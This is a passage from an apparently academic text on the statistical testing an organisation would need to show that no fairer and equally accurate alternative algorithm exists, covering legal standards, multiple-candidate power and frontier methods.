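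To prove that no alternative exists, an organisation first needs to know what would count as one. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists legal formulations including "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and a practice that would "serve the same purpose". In an improvability test, the first suggests an accuracy margin of zero and the second a slightly negative one. The rules on cost have also varied. Hays and colleagues note that in 2020 the housing department said firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative.

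The organisation would then have to reverse the null hypothesis, making it that at least one permitted algorithm *is* an improvement by the chosen margins. The margins must require a minimum gain, because no finite sample can exclude arbitrarily small improvements. With a fixed list of candidates, the organisation has to show that each one fails at least one requirement. This is another intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for the number of candidates. But the organisation can rule out a candidate on any of the three requirements, so each of those tests needs a level of $\alpha/3$.

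Ruling out every candidate is harder when the list is long. Suppose 20 candidates each raise accuracy by five points in both groups, leaving the gap between the groups unchanged, and the organisation wants to show that none reduces the gap by five points or more. With 1,000 people per group and independent results, it has an 87% chance of showing this for any one candidate, but only a 7% chance of showing it for all 20. With 5,000 people per group, it is almost certain to show it for all 20.

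No list covers every possible algorithm, so a broader claim needs the frontier method. A failure to reject in the test by Liu and colleagues does not prove that no better algorithm exists, because that is also their null hypothesis. An upper confidence limit on the overlap between the feasible set and the improvement region would be more useful. In the earlier hospital example, the overlap of six points, measured vertically, means that no algorithm using the same inputs can reduce group $r$'s error rate by more than six points. But the confidence limit would depend on good predictions, and badly trained models would bias it in the organisation's favour.

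The organisation can also test its search on a problem where it knows a better algorithm exists. In the worked example, it could damage the status quo algorithm by reversing a random 5% of its decisions for group $r$ and 15% for group $b$. The original is then more accurate than the damaged version by 2 points for group $r$ and 3.6 points for group $b$, and its accuracy gap between the groups is 1.6 points smaller. If the search cannot find anything better than the damaged version, its failure to beat the original is weak evidence that no improvement exists.
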